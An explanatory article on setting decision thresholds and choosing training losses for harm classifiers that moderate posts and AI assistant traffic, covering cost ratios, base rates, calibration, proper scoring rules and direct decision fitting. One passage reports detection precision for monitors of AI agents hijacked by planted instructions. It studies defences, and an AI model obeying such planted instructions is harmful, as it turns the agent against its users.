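# Training harm classifiers for the decision threshold at which they will be deployed

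## What does a harm classifier decide, and what is its operating point?

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a message, a post or a whole conversation and returns a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Social platforms run these models on users' posts, and developers of AI assistants run them on requests and replies. People could not do this work alone. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

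### From score to action

A classifier's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. Messages that score above it may be blocked or sent to a person, and the rest go through. Iris Content Guard, an open-weight classifier for conversations with AI assistants, is a typical case. As Ovalle, Proud and colleagues explain in *Iris Content Guard* (2026), the model returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy, and by default it flags an item when any of them reaches 0.5. They advise teams to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations. Teams can also set different thresholds and actions for different categories.

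Platforms often use two thresholds. In the practice Lykouris and Weng describe, the system removes posts with estimated harm above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human review. What a threshold separates also depends on where the content comes from. For posts that users have reported, *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) places the threshold between automatic filtering and human review. For the stream of all new posts, which is too large for moderators to read, the threshold separates review from no inspection. Each threshold still sets a yes-or-no decision whose errors have their own consequences, and any action above it counts here as a flag.

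### The threshold that the costs imply

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. A flag on a harmless message is a false positive and costs C_FP. A harmful message that goes through is a false negative and costs C_FN. Correct decisions, for now, cost nothing. The expected cost of flagging the message is then (1 − p)·C_FP, and the expected cost of letting it through is p·C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

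(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN,

and solving for p gives the rule: flag when p is above

c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false flag, c is 1/20, or 0.05, and the system should flag a message even if it is 94% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can rationally refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

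Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves c unchanged. The formula omits the share of harmful traffic because p already reflects it. The baseline for the costs needs care. Reviewing a message takes a reviewer's time whether or not the message is harmful, so a correct flag also has a cost, and C_FN should be the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct flag. Elkan finds a mistake of this kind in the cost table for a standard German credit dataset. The table includes a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases.

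The seriousness of an error can also differ from case to case. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, derive a general form in which c varies with the features of the case, so a request about nerve agents could have a lower threshold than an insult.

The common default threshold of 0.5 is right only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. For rare events it can be useless, as Vinciotti and Hand (2003) explain with credit data in *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes*. If 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and no transaction looks more likely than not to be fraud, a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, yet the error rate is only 0.1%.

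### Error rates, precision and rare harm

Over a stream of traffic, each threshold produces a pair of rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags; the literature also calls it recall or the true-positive rate (TPR). The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses, 1 − TPR. A classifier's operating point is its pair of false-positive rate and detection rate at the chosen threshold. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, the expected cost per message is

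π·FNR·C_FN + (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP.

Apart from notation, this is the loss that Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, use to compare classifiers. A reviewer, however, sees only the flags, and for the reviewer the number that counts is precision, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Take a service with a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and two possible settings for its classifier.

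| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.05% | 800 | about 500 | about 62% |

The loose setting finds 100 more harmful messages and produces about 9,490 more false flags. By the expected-cost formula, it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 95 false flags. The threshold formula gives the same answer. If both settings use the same score, about 1% of the messages that only the loose setting flags are harmful, and a cost ratio of 95 gives c = 1/96, also about 1%.

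Precision depends on π, the share of traffic that is harmful, and estimates of π vary widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor for misuse, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use. The estimates aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI counts narrow categories on one product and the 8% covers malicious queries of every kind. But the range shows why a precision figure is almost meaningless without a base rate. A classifier with the loose setting above would have a precision of 89% if 8% of traffic were harmful, 4% if 0.05% were, and less than 1% if 0.01% were.

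Computer security researchers faced this problem long before developers of AI assistants did. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that finds every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its detection rate falls to 70%, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%, but if its false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000 instead, the share drops to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. From studies of plant operators, he also infers that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false. The loose setting in the table produces a much higher share of false alarms than that.

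Lowering the threshold moves the operating point along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a popular summary, but it averages over thresholds that no deployment would use, including those that flag half of all harmless traffic, and it does not depend on π.

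A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has redirected through planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates and one session in 1,000 under attack, its precision would be about 0.004.

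Choosing a classifier by a summary measure can also lead to the wrong choice. In a test from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the monitor with the largest area under the full ROC curve was a probe that reads a language model's internal activations, but three classifiers built on language models did better at false-positive rates below 10%. The gap is larger in Iris Content Guard's evaluation, where Iris and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have almost the same F1 on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%). F1 combines precision and detection rate in a single number. When each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris detects 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek detects 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 or 1, so that raising the threshold does little to separate harmful requests from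 safe ones. They used their own test set, so the exact figures may not carry over to other traffic.

### Three ways to state an operating point

A team can specify a deployment's operating point as a cost ratio, a false-positive budget or a review capacity. A cost ratio gives c directly through the formula, but the team can use c as the threshold on the score only if the score is a calibrated probability. The team must also be willing to state how bad a missed harm is relative to a false positive.

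A false-positive budget is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. To meet it, the team scores a held-out sample of harmless items and takes the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. A threshold that meets the limit on the sample can still exceed it on new traffic by chance. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, correct for the size of the sample, which gives a guarantee as long as new traffic resembles the sample. With Anthropic's Claude as the classifier, the correction cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but also lowered detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. With single-run scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 1% limit left detection at 56.4%, which the researchers consider too low to deploy.

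Review capacity limits the total number of flags, both correct and false. The team ranks items by score and cuts the list where its reviewers run out of time, a procedure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues link to medical and other screening. In the example above, a team that can read 1,300 messages a day ends up at the strict setting. A surge of harmful messages would raise that team's threshold, whereas a threshold set from a false-positive budget would not change and the queue would grow. Lykouris and Weng criticize fixed thresholds partly because the arrival of posts and the number of reviewers both fluctuate. On a platform with many markets and review queues, the interactions are hard to work out by hand, and *QUEST* (2021) uses simulation to search for good thresholds.

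A budget or a capacity limit implies a judgment about how bad a missed harm is relative to a false flag, even if nobody writes it down. A team that picks the strict setting over the loose one is acting as if one missed harm is less bad than about 95 false flags.

### Calibration, log loss and misspecification

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often items are harmful, so that one in five items with a score of 0.2 is harmful. Suppose 500 messages have that score. If 100 of them are harmful, the classifier is calibrated at that score. If only 25 are, the true risk is 5%, and a team with c = 0.1 flags all 500 when it should flag none.

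Log loss, also called binary cross-entropy, is the usual training objective for classifiers that output probabilities, and Ovalle and colleagues used it for Iris. The loss for each item is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. A harmful message with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model reports the true probability, but it counts errors at every possible threshold, not only at c.

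A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. Suppose the risk in a conversation rises over the first ten turns and then falls. If a logistic regression has a single coefficient for length, its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the conversation gets longer, so it will be wrong at some lengths whatever the coefficient.

When a model is misspecified, the training method determines where its errors fall. Elliott and Lieli point out that standard methods optimize overall fit, regardless of where the true probability crosses the threshold c. The resulting fit can be the best available on average but poor near c, the only place where a small error changes a decision.

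A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. If one in 1,000 messages is harmful, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated. Its average log loss is about 0.008, far below the 0.69 of a classifier that gives every message 0.5. But it flags nothing at any threshold above 0.001 and everything at any threshold below it. Elkan notes that the decision-tree program C4.5 often produces such a classifier when one class is rare, because it prunes its tree to a single node that assigns every item to the common class.

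Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose the classifier gives 10,000 messages a score of 0.05, of which 500 are harmful, and gives the other 990,000 a score of about 0.0005, of which another 500 are harmful. Its scores are calibrated and informative, but at c = 0.1 it flags nothing and so detects no harm. Flagging nothing is the best decision these scores allow, because they separate harmful from harmless messages so poorly. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, reports a similar pattern. Dedicated safety classifiers were better calibrated than general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms, but they could miss more harm outside the categories they were built for.

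A model that ranks items better can still have a higher expected loss, depending on how the user sets the threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes model that ranks items well (AUROC 0.791) with a decision tree that ranks them less well (0.671) but gives better probabilities. The tree has the lower expected loss (0.231 against 0.328) when the threshold equals the cost proportion, as the formula for c prescribes, but naive Bayes has the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248) when the threshold depends only on the ranking.

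Vinciotti and Hand think it is reasonable to leave costs out of the probability estimates if the model is flexible enough to contain the true probabilities, but they add that one can seldom be confident that it is. A developer who knows the intended operating point can therefore either train for good probability estimates everywhere and set the threshold later, or take the threshold into account during training.

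## Why does no single probability estimate suit every loss when the model is wrong?

No training loss is neutral between thresholds, even one meant to produce good probability estimates everywhere. Log loss and its main alternative, the Brier score (the squared difference between score and outcome), both add up the losses from acting on the score at every threshold between 0 and 1, but they weight those thresholds differently. If the model can reproduce the true probabilities, the weights make no difference with enough data, because the true probabilities are best at every threshold. A misspecified model must get some probabilities wrong, and the weights determine which ones.

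### One forecast, many thresholds

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2016), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, illustrate the problem with a coastal town where fishermen and restaurant owners act on the same published probability of a storm. A fisherman who stays in port when no storm comes loses a day's catch but saves fuel, while one who sails into a storm can lose his equipment or his life. Fishermen therefore have a low threshold for staying in port, say 0.25. Restaurant owners hire fewer staff when they expect a storm. If a storm comes without warning, tourists are already in town and spend more time in restaurants, which are fully staffed, whereas a false alarm keeps tourists away. Restaurant owners therefore have a high threshold for cutting staff, say 0.75.

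An error in a forecast affects only the people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose the forecast is 0.4, so the fishermen stay in port and the restaurants hire a full staff. If the true probability is 0.2, the error harms only the fishermen, who should have sailed. If it is 0.8, the error harms only the restaurants, which should have cut their staff.

### How a loss weights the thresholds

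If the losses are scaled so that a false flag has loss c and a miss has loss 1 − c, the threshold they imply is c. For a message with true probability of harm p and classifier score q, acting on q instead of p raises the expected loss by |p − c| if c lies between p and q. Otherwise the action is the same and the error adds no loss.

Now give each threshold a weight ν(c) and add up the costs. A harmful message with score q gets through at every threshold above q, and a harmless one triggers a false flag at every threshold below q. The weighted totals are

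loss on a harmful message = ∫ (1 − c)·ν(c) dc, from c = q to 1,

loss on a harmless message = ∫ c·ν(c) dc, from c = 0 to q.

Any loss built in this way is proper, because reporting the true probability leads to the action with the lowest expected loss at every threshold. If ν is positive almost everywhere, the loss is strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Conversely, apart from technical exceptions, every proper loss has this form for some ν. This result began with Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), who wanted to score students on how sure they were of each answer, so that a student could maximize the expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, they derived the condition that such a scoring system must meet for questions with two possible answers. Schervish generalized the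 result in 1989, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) recounts.

Finding ν for a given loss takes one differentiation. By the first formula, the slope of the loss on a harmful message is −(1 − q)·ν(q). Log loss on a harmful message is −ln q, with slope −1/q, so

ν(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)).

The Brier score on a harmful message is (1 − q)², with slope −2(1 − q), so ν(c) = 2 at every threshold. Putting the log loss and Brier weights into the second formula gives −ln(1 − q) and q² respectively, the correct losses on a harmless message.

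Elliott and colleagues list ν for six losses, including two asymmetric ones they label As1 and As2. The last two columns of the table below give each loss's weight relative to its own weight at c = 0.5.

| Loss | ν(c), up to scale | Relative weight at c = 0.05 | Relative weight at c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Brier | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
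| Boosting | (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 12 | 12 |
| As1 | 1/c | 10 | 0.53 |
| As2 | 1/(1 − c) | 0.53 | 10 |

Log loss puts extra weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. It spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold, ln(c/(1 − c)), so the range from 1% to 2% counts as much as the range from 50% to 67%. Under the Brier score, the range from 50% to 67% counts about 17 times as much. For example, a score of 0.03 for a message whose true probability is 0.06 and a score of 0.53 for one whose true probability is 0.50 are both off by 0.03, and each error adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. The expected log loss rises by about 0.012 for the first message and 0.002 for the second. Log loss is therefore a more natural default than the Brier score when misses are much worse than false flags, because the threshold is then low.

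*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this numerically for rules that combine several forecasts. A bettor who relies on a forecast does worse on average than one who knows the true probabilities, by an amount equal to the forecast's excess log loss. Adding up the excess decision loss at every threshold c, with weight 1/(c(1 − c)), should give the same figure. For a rule that averages the forecasts, both calculations give 0.0891 bits per round.

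The four standard losses in the table are symmetric around 0.5, so they give equal weight to a deployment where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag and one where a false flag is 19 times as bad as a miss. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why this symmetry should suit forecasts in general. A team whose classifier will run at c = 0.05 gains nothing from accuracy around 0.95, but log loss gives accuracy around 0.05 and 0.95 equal weight. As1 keeps a high weight on low thresholds and drops most of the weight on high ones.

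*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts Hand's result that the AUROC of a calibrated classifier also corresponds to an average of costs over thresholds, and calls the distribution of cost ratios in that average undesirable. It adds that this representation assumes decision makers set their thresholds optimally for their costs. Because proper losses weight thresholds differently, two of them can rank the same forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) says this is not uncommon in practice and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper loss over the others.

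### Why the losses agree on a correct model and split on a wrong one

Suppose some setting θ₀ of the model's parameters gives the true probability for every message. The expected value of a strictly proper loss is lowest at the true probability, so θ₀ minimizes the expected loss on every message at once, and no message has to be fitted worse to fit another better. With enough data, training with any strictly proper loss therefore leads to the same probabilities. The choice of loss affects only how fast the estimates converge. Log loss has the advantage here because minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, which is efficient when the model is correct.

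Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, prove that minimizing the expected loss recovers the true probabilities only if the model class contains them. Otherwise, it gives the closest available fit, meaning the one whose expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the least. This excess depends on which loss is used, so the closest fit can differ between losses.

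Two fits of the same model can give different probabilities. For example, say a service receives equal numbers of two types of message. Type A is harmful 2% of the time and type B 20% of the time, but the model must give type B exactly twice the score of type A.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Fit with the lowest log loss | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Fit with the lowest Brier score | 0.084 | 0.168 |

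The log-loss fit is closer to the truth for the rare harm in type A, and the Brier fit is closer for type B. At c = 0.08, the Brier fit wrongly flags all of type A and the log-loss fit makes no mistake. At c = 0.16, the log-loss fit wrongly lets all of type B through and the Brier fit makes no mistake. Neither fit is better overall, because the answer depends on c. (Re-thresholding would repair both errors here, since both fits give type B the higher score, but that will not always work.)

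### When the choice of loss changes decisions

Different losses can still produce the same estimates when the model is wrong. A model that gives every message the same score is badly misspecified, yet every strictly proper loss sets that score to the overall share of harmful messages. Elliott and colleagues looked for the conditions under which the choice of loss makes no difference.

They combine log loss and As1 into one composite loss,

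(1 − λ)·log loss + λ·As1,

whose threshold weight function is (1 − λc)/(c(1 − c)). At λ = 0 it is log loss, and raising λ takes weight away from high thresholds. They then ask how the limiting parameter θ*, the value that the fit approaches with unlimited data, moves as λ rises. For a logistic model with one feature x and no intercept, the log-loss fit makes the average of (p − q)·x equal to zero. A small step toward As1 leaves θ* in place only if the average of (p − q)·q·x is also zero. If the model is correct, p equals q everywhere and both averages vanish. If it is wrong, there is usually no reason why the second should.

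Symmetry can make a single estimate suit every loss. A theorem by Elliott and colleagues assumes that the true probability at −x is one minus the true probability at x, that the model has the same symmetry, and that the values of x are distributed symmetrically around zero. Under these conditions, θ* is the same for every loss if and only if the model's overestimates and underestimates, suitably weighted, balance on each side of zero. Logit and probit models have the required symmetry, but Elliott and colleagues say that the other two conditions may be unrealistic. Harm classifiers clearly cannot meet them, because together they imply that exactly half of all cases are positive, which rules out a stream in which 1% of messages are harmful.

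They simulated four processes to see what happens when the symmetry fails, and fitted a logistic model with log odds θx to a million observations from each. Process 1 meets the symmetry conditions. Process 2 breaks the symmetry of the true probability, process 3 breaks the symmetry of x, and process 4 breaks both. In each process x is uniform over the range shown, and the last six columns give the limiting value of θ under each loss.

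| Process | True log odds | Range of x | Log | Brier | Spherical | Boosting | As1 | As2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 4 | √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

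In process 1, all six losses agree even though the model is badly wrong. In process 2, the four symmetric losses agree with one another, but As1 and As2 differ from them. In processes 3 and 4, all six differ.

Elliott and colleagues also computed how often two fits lead to different decisions, since a difference in parameters matters only if it changes a decision. In process 2, switching from log loss to an asymmetric loss changes 5% of decisions at c = 0.6 and 12% at c = 0.7. In processes 3 and 4, switching from log loss to another symmetric loss changes few decisions at c = 0.6, but at higher thresholds it changes up to about 15% in process 3 and 17.5% in process 4.

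The limiting parameters for process 4 determine who gains from each loss. At c = 0.75, the right policy is to act when x is above 1.21. The log-loss fit acts above 2.55 and is wrong in about 13% of cases, while the spherical fit acts above 1.69 and is wrong in about 5%. At c = 0.9, the right cutoff is 4.83. The log-loss fit, with a cutoff of 5.11, is wrong in 3% of cases, and the spherical fit, with a cutoff of 3.38, is wrong in 14%. This pattern is consistent with the weights, since the spherical loss concentrates on middling thresholds and log loss on extreme ones. Similarly, in process 2, As1 leads to more correct decisions for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, which in effect favors the fishermen, and As2 does so for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8.

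These comparisons assume unlimited data. With little data, a loss that would eventually lead to the best parameters can still do worse because its estimates are noisier. Elliott and colleagues ran the same four processes with only 120 training observations and compared training with the evaluation loss to always training with log loss. They used five evaluation losses, and matching the training loss to the evaluation loss did better in more than half of the simulations for 13 of the 20 combinations of loss and process. In process 3, matching did better in 53% to 82% of simulations. In process 4, where the limiting parameters differ so much, it did better in only about half, because the middle 80% of spherical estimates spanned a range of 1.58, against 0.23 for log loss. Most machine learning datasets are much larger than 120 examples, but examples of a rare kind of harm can be just as scarce.

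*Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) analyzes a procedure that fits each candidate model with one score and then compares the candidates with another. The procedure converges as data accumulate, but the model it selects may not be the closest to the truth under either score. A team that trains several classifiers with log loss and picks one by its Brier score faces a similar problem.

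Elliott and colleagues conclude that a probability forecast always depends on a loss function. A forecaster who must serve many thresholds still has good reason to publish a probability forecast, but a team with a single threshold c has other options, such as fitting the decision directly.

### The defense of log loss

A developer who does not know the eventual threshold might still want the safest loss, and there is a theorem in favor of log loss. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, consider all binary losses that are smooth, proper and convex in the score. They prove that, for every true probability p and score q,

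excess of the other loss ≤ C × excess log loss,

where C is a constant that depends on the other loss but not on p or q. It can be any number above half of that loss's weight at c = 0.5. For the Brier score any C above 1 will do, which gives (p − q)² ≤ excess log loss. So a model with a small excess log loss also has a small excess under every other loss in the class.

The inequality follows from the threshold weights. Convexity limits how fast a loss's weight ν(c) can grow as c approaches 0 or 1. Log loss's weight grows fast enough there that, multiplied by C, it is at least as large as the weight of any other loss in the class at every threshold. An excess loss is a weighted sum of the losses at the thresholds between p and q, so the same bound holds for the excess losses.

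Painsky and Wornell illustrate the benefit with rain forecasts in a longer version of the work, *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018). They took 33,134 forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, some of which gave a zero probability of rain when it then rained, making the log loss infinite. A logistic regression on the original forecasts, fitted to data from an earlier month, reduced the log loss to 0.234. This corrected the overconfident zeros while barely changing the Brier score (from 0.0676 to 0.0675) or the error rate at the bureau's threshold of 0.35 (from 0.0898 to 0.0901). However, the test is weak evidence about decisions, because it rained in only 9% of cases and a forecaster who never predicted rain would also have had an error rate of about 0.09.

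The theorem is less useful when the model is misspecified. With a correct model and enough data, the excess log loss goes to zero, which forces the other excesses to zero too. A misspecified model can only reduce the excess log loss to some minimum above zero, so the bound stays above zero as well. In the example with two types of message, that minimum is 0.0196, so the theorem guarantees that the excess Brier score is at most about 0.0196. The log-loss fit's actual excess Brier score is 0.0028, and the lowest the model could reach is 0.0026. The guarantee is far too loose to show whether the log-loss fit is a good choice under the Brier score. Painsky and Wornell describe it as an "untight" approximation to the best fit under another loss.

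The theorem also leaves out the case that matters most to a team with one threshold. The cost at a single c corresponds to a ν with all its weight at one point, so it is not a smooth loss. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, proves that if the training loss has a bounded weight around c, as log loss does, no constant multiple of the excess training loss can bound the cost of wrong decisions at c. The proof places the true probability just below c and the score just above it. With c = 0.05, a true probability of 0.04 and a score of 0.06, the wrong decision costs 0.01, about 2.5 times the excess log loss. With 0.049 and 0.051, it costs 0.001, about 24 times the excess log loss. The ratio grows without limit as the two move closer together.

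The remaining bound involves a square root. Mey and Loog show that |p − q| is at most the square root of half the excess log loss, and the loss from a wrong decision at c is never more than |p − q|. This bound is demanding when harm is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful and c = 0.05, flagging nothing gives an average decision loss of 0.0095 per message. The bound guarantees a smaller decision loss only if the average excess log loss is below about 0.00018. By comparison, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.01 has a total log loss of only 0.056. A classifier can make excellent decisions without coming so close to the true probabilities, but this bound does not guarantee that it will.

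### What fitting a wrong model can guarantee

Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, show that the square root reflects a real limit of the losses, not just a weakness of the proofs. They measure a model's error by the average of |p − q| over all cases, which limits the excess cost at any threshold. Let ε be the smallest error that any model in the class attains. They prove that neither squared loss, which is the Brier score for yes-or-no outcomes, nor log loss can guarantee selecting a model whose error is at most a fixed multiple of ε, even with unlimited data and only two models to choose from. In their constructions, the loss selects a model with error ½√ε. When the better model's error is 0.01, the selected model's is 0.05, and when the better model's is 0.0001, the selected model's is 0.005, which is 50 times as much. For log loss, this happens even when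 all scores lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and if scores can approach 0 and 1, the selected model's error can stay well above zero while ε approaches zero.

When every available model is wrong, the best one depends on the loss. Suppose one model is exactly right on 99% of messages and off by 1 on the rest, while another is off by 0.05 on every message. The first has the lower average absolute error (0.01 versus 0.05), but the second has the lower average squared error (0.0025 versus 0.01). Squared loss therefore selects the model that is slightly wrong everywhere.

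That need not be a bad choice for a harm classifier. If each message is either certainly harmful or certainly harmless, the model that is off by 0.05 everywhere makes no wrong decisions at any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95, whereas the other gets 1% of messages wrong. Average error gives only an upper bound on the loss from decisions, and a model's actual loss can be far lower. The result of Li and colleagues therefore rules out a general guarantee for log-loss training, but it does not show that such training leads to poor decisions at a particular c.

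They also analyze a method that does better by their measure. For each candidate model, every other model in the class acts as a challenger. In each case, the challenger bets that the outcome will be above the candidate's score if its own score is higher, and below if its own score is lower. The method selects the candidate whose most successful challenger wins the least. Its average error is at most 3ε plus a term that vanishes as the data grow, and Li and colleagues prove that no method that must return a model from the class can guarantee a smaller multiple of ε. The method still does not account for c, since an error of 0.05 counts the same at every level of risk.

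Misspecification also slows learning. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) examines how quickly the expected loss approaches that of the best model in the class. When a logistic regression is correct, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If the truth departs even slightly from the model, the gap for a method that returns a single logistic regression can shrink only at a rate of 1/√n until n is very large. Averaging the predictions of many models from the class restores a rate close to 1/n. In one of the paper's examples, the best single model has no predictive power, yet a mixture of two models predicts perfectly. But the averaging method the paper recommends converges to the best single model as data accumulate, so it does not change the thresholds at which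 the fit works well.

How much the choice of loss matters depends on the case. Sharma examines it in a simulation that compares log loss, the Brier score and two losses weighted toward the thresholds that three groups of users might have. One of the weighted losses uses the average distribution of thresholds across the groups. The other, which Sharma calls the envelope loss, follows whichever group is most concentrated at each threshold and has the best worst-case guarantee of its kind. Sharma trains the same logistic regression with each loss on 1,500 examples and measures the excess decision cost for the worst-off group, averaged over 20 runs.

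| Training loss | Excess cost, correct model | Excess cost, misspecified model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.00027 | 0.01770 |
| Brier | 0.00032 | 0.01697 |
| Average of the groups | 0.00032 | 0.01696 |
| Envelope | 0.00030 | 0.01698 |

Log loss did best on average when the model was correct, though its lead was within the margin of error, and it did worst when the model was misspecified. Despite its guarantee, the envelope loss beat the Brier score only slightly when the model was correct and not at all when it was misspecified. Misspecification raised the excess cost about 66-fold, and switching away from log loss then reduced it by only about 4%. A model that could represent the curves and interactions in Sharma's data would have helped far more than any choice among these four losses. But all four spread their weight over a wide range of thresholds, so the simulation does not measure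 what a team could gain by training for a single threshold.

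## What is gained by fitting the decision rule directly?

A team with a single threshold c can put all the weight of its training loss at c. Each harmful message that scores below c then adds 1 − c to the loss, each harmless message that scores above c adds c, and all other messages add nothing. The team is therefore training directly on the loss from its decisions. Economists have studied this kind of training since the 1970s. With enough data, it leads to decisions at least as good as those from maximum likelihood with the same model, and they can be much better when the model is misspecified. But the method overfits easily, and the best fit is hard to compute.

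### From maximum score to maximum utility

Charles Manski introduced the maximum score estimator in 1975 and extended its theory in 1985. It fits a linear score x′θ, where x holds the features and θ the coefficients. With outcomes coded as y = 1 and y = −1, it chooses the θ that maximizes the average of

y · sign(x′θ).

Each correct prediction adds one to the sum and each wrong one subtracts one, however far the score is from zero. Since all errors count equally, the implied threshold is 0.5.

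Manski and Thompson (1989) allowed for other constant thresholds. They also noted that if the probability p(x) always rises with the score, it crosses the threshold only once. A linear rule can then make every decision correctly, even if nobody knows the shape of p(x).

The maximum utility estimator of Elliott and Lieli, which appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2013, lets the costs vary from case to case and allows nonlinear scores. It maximizes the average of

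b(x) · [y + 1 − 2c(x)] · sign(h(x, θ)),

where h is the score, and a positive score leads to a flag. The threshold c(x) comes from the costs of errors as before, and b(x) measures how much is at stake. If correct decisions cost nothing, b is C_FP + C_FN. A flag on a harmful message then adds 2·C_FN to the sum and a miss subtracts the same amount. A harmless message adds 2·C_FP if it goes through and subtracts 2·C_FP if the classifier flags it. Maximizing utility therefore means minimizing the total cost of errors on the training data.

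For a given message, c(x) sets how bad a false flag is relative to a miss, while b(x) sets how much that message counts compared with others. With enough data, b(x) makes no difference if the model can make every decision correctly. If it can't, b(x) influences which messages the model gets wrong.

### Why only the crossing points matter

The best decision depends only on whether the probability of harm, p(x), is above or below the threshold, c(x). A model's probability estimates can therefore be wrong for almost every input and still lead to the best decisions, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

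In the earlier example of a conversation whose risk rises for ten turns and then falls, suppose the risk is above c only between turns 4 and 18. If t is the number of turns, the score (t − 4)(18 − t) is positive between those turns and negative outside them. Its sign gives the correct decision every time, although the score doesn't show how high the risk climbs or how quickly it falls. A linear score changes sign only once, so it has to be wrong on one side of that interval, but fitting it directly at least leads to the less serious mistake.

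Elliott and Lieli prove a more general result for a constant threshold. If the probability p(x) depends on a weighted sum of the features and crosses the threshold a finite number of times, some polynomial gives the same decisions as p(x). The modeler has to choose a polynomial that can cross the threshold enough times, but does not need the formula for p(x).

A wrong decision raises the expected loss by the distance between p(x) and c(x). *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (Su, 2019) shows that when the stakes vary, this distance is multiplied by b(x). A small error in locating the point where p(x) crosses c(x) adds little to the expected loss, because the two are close there.

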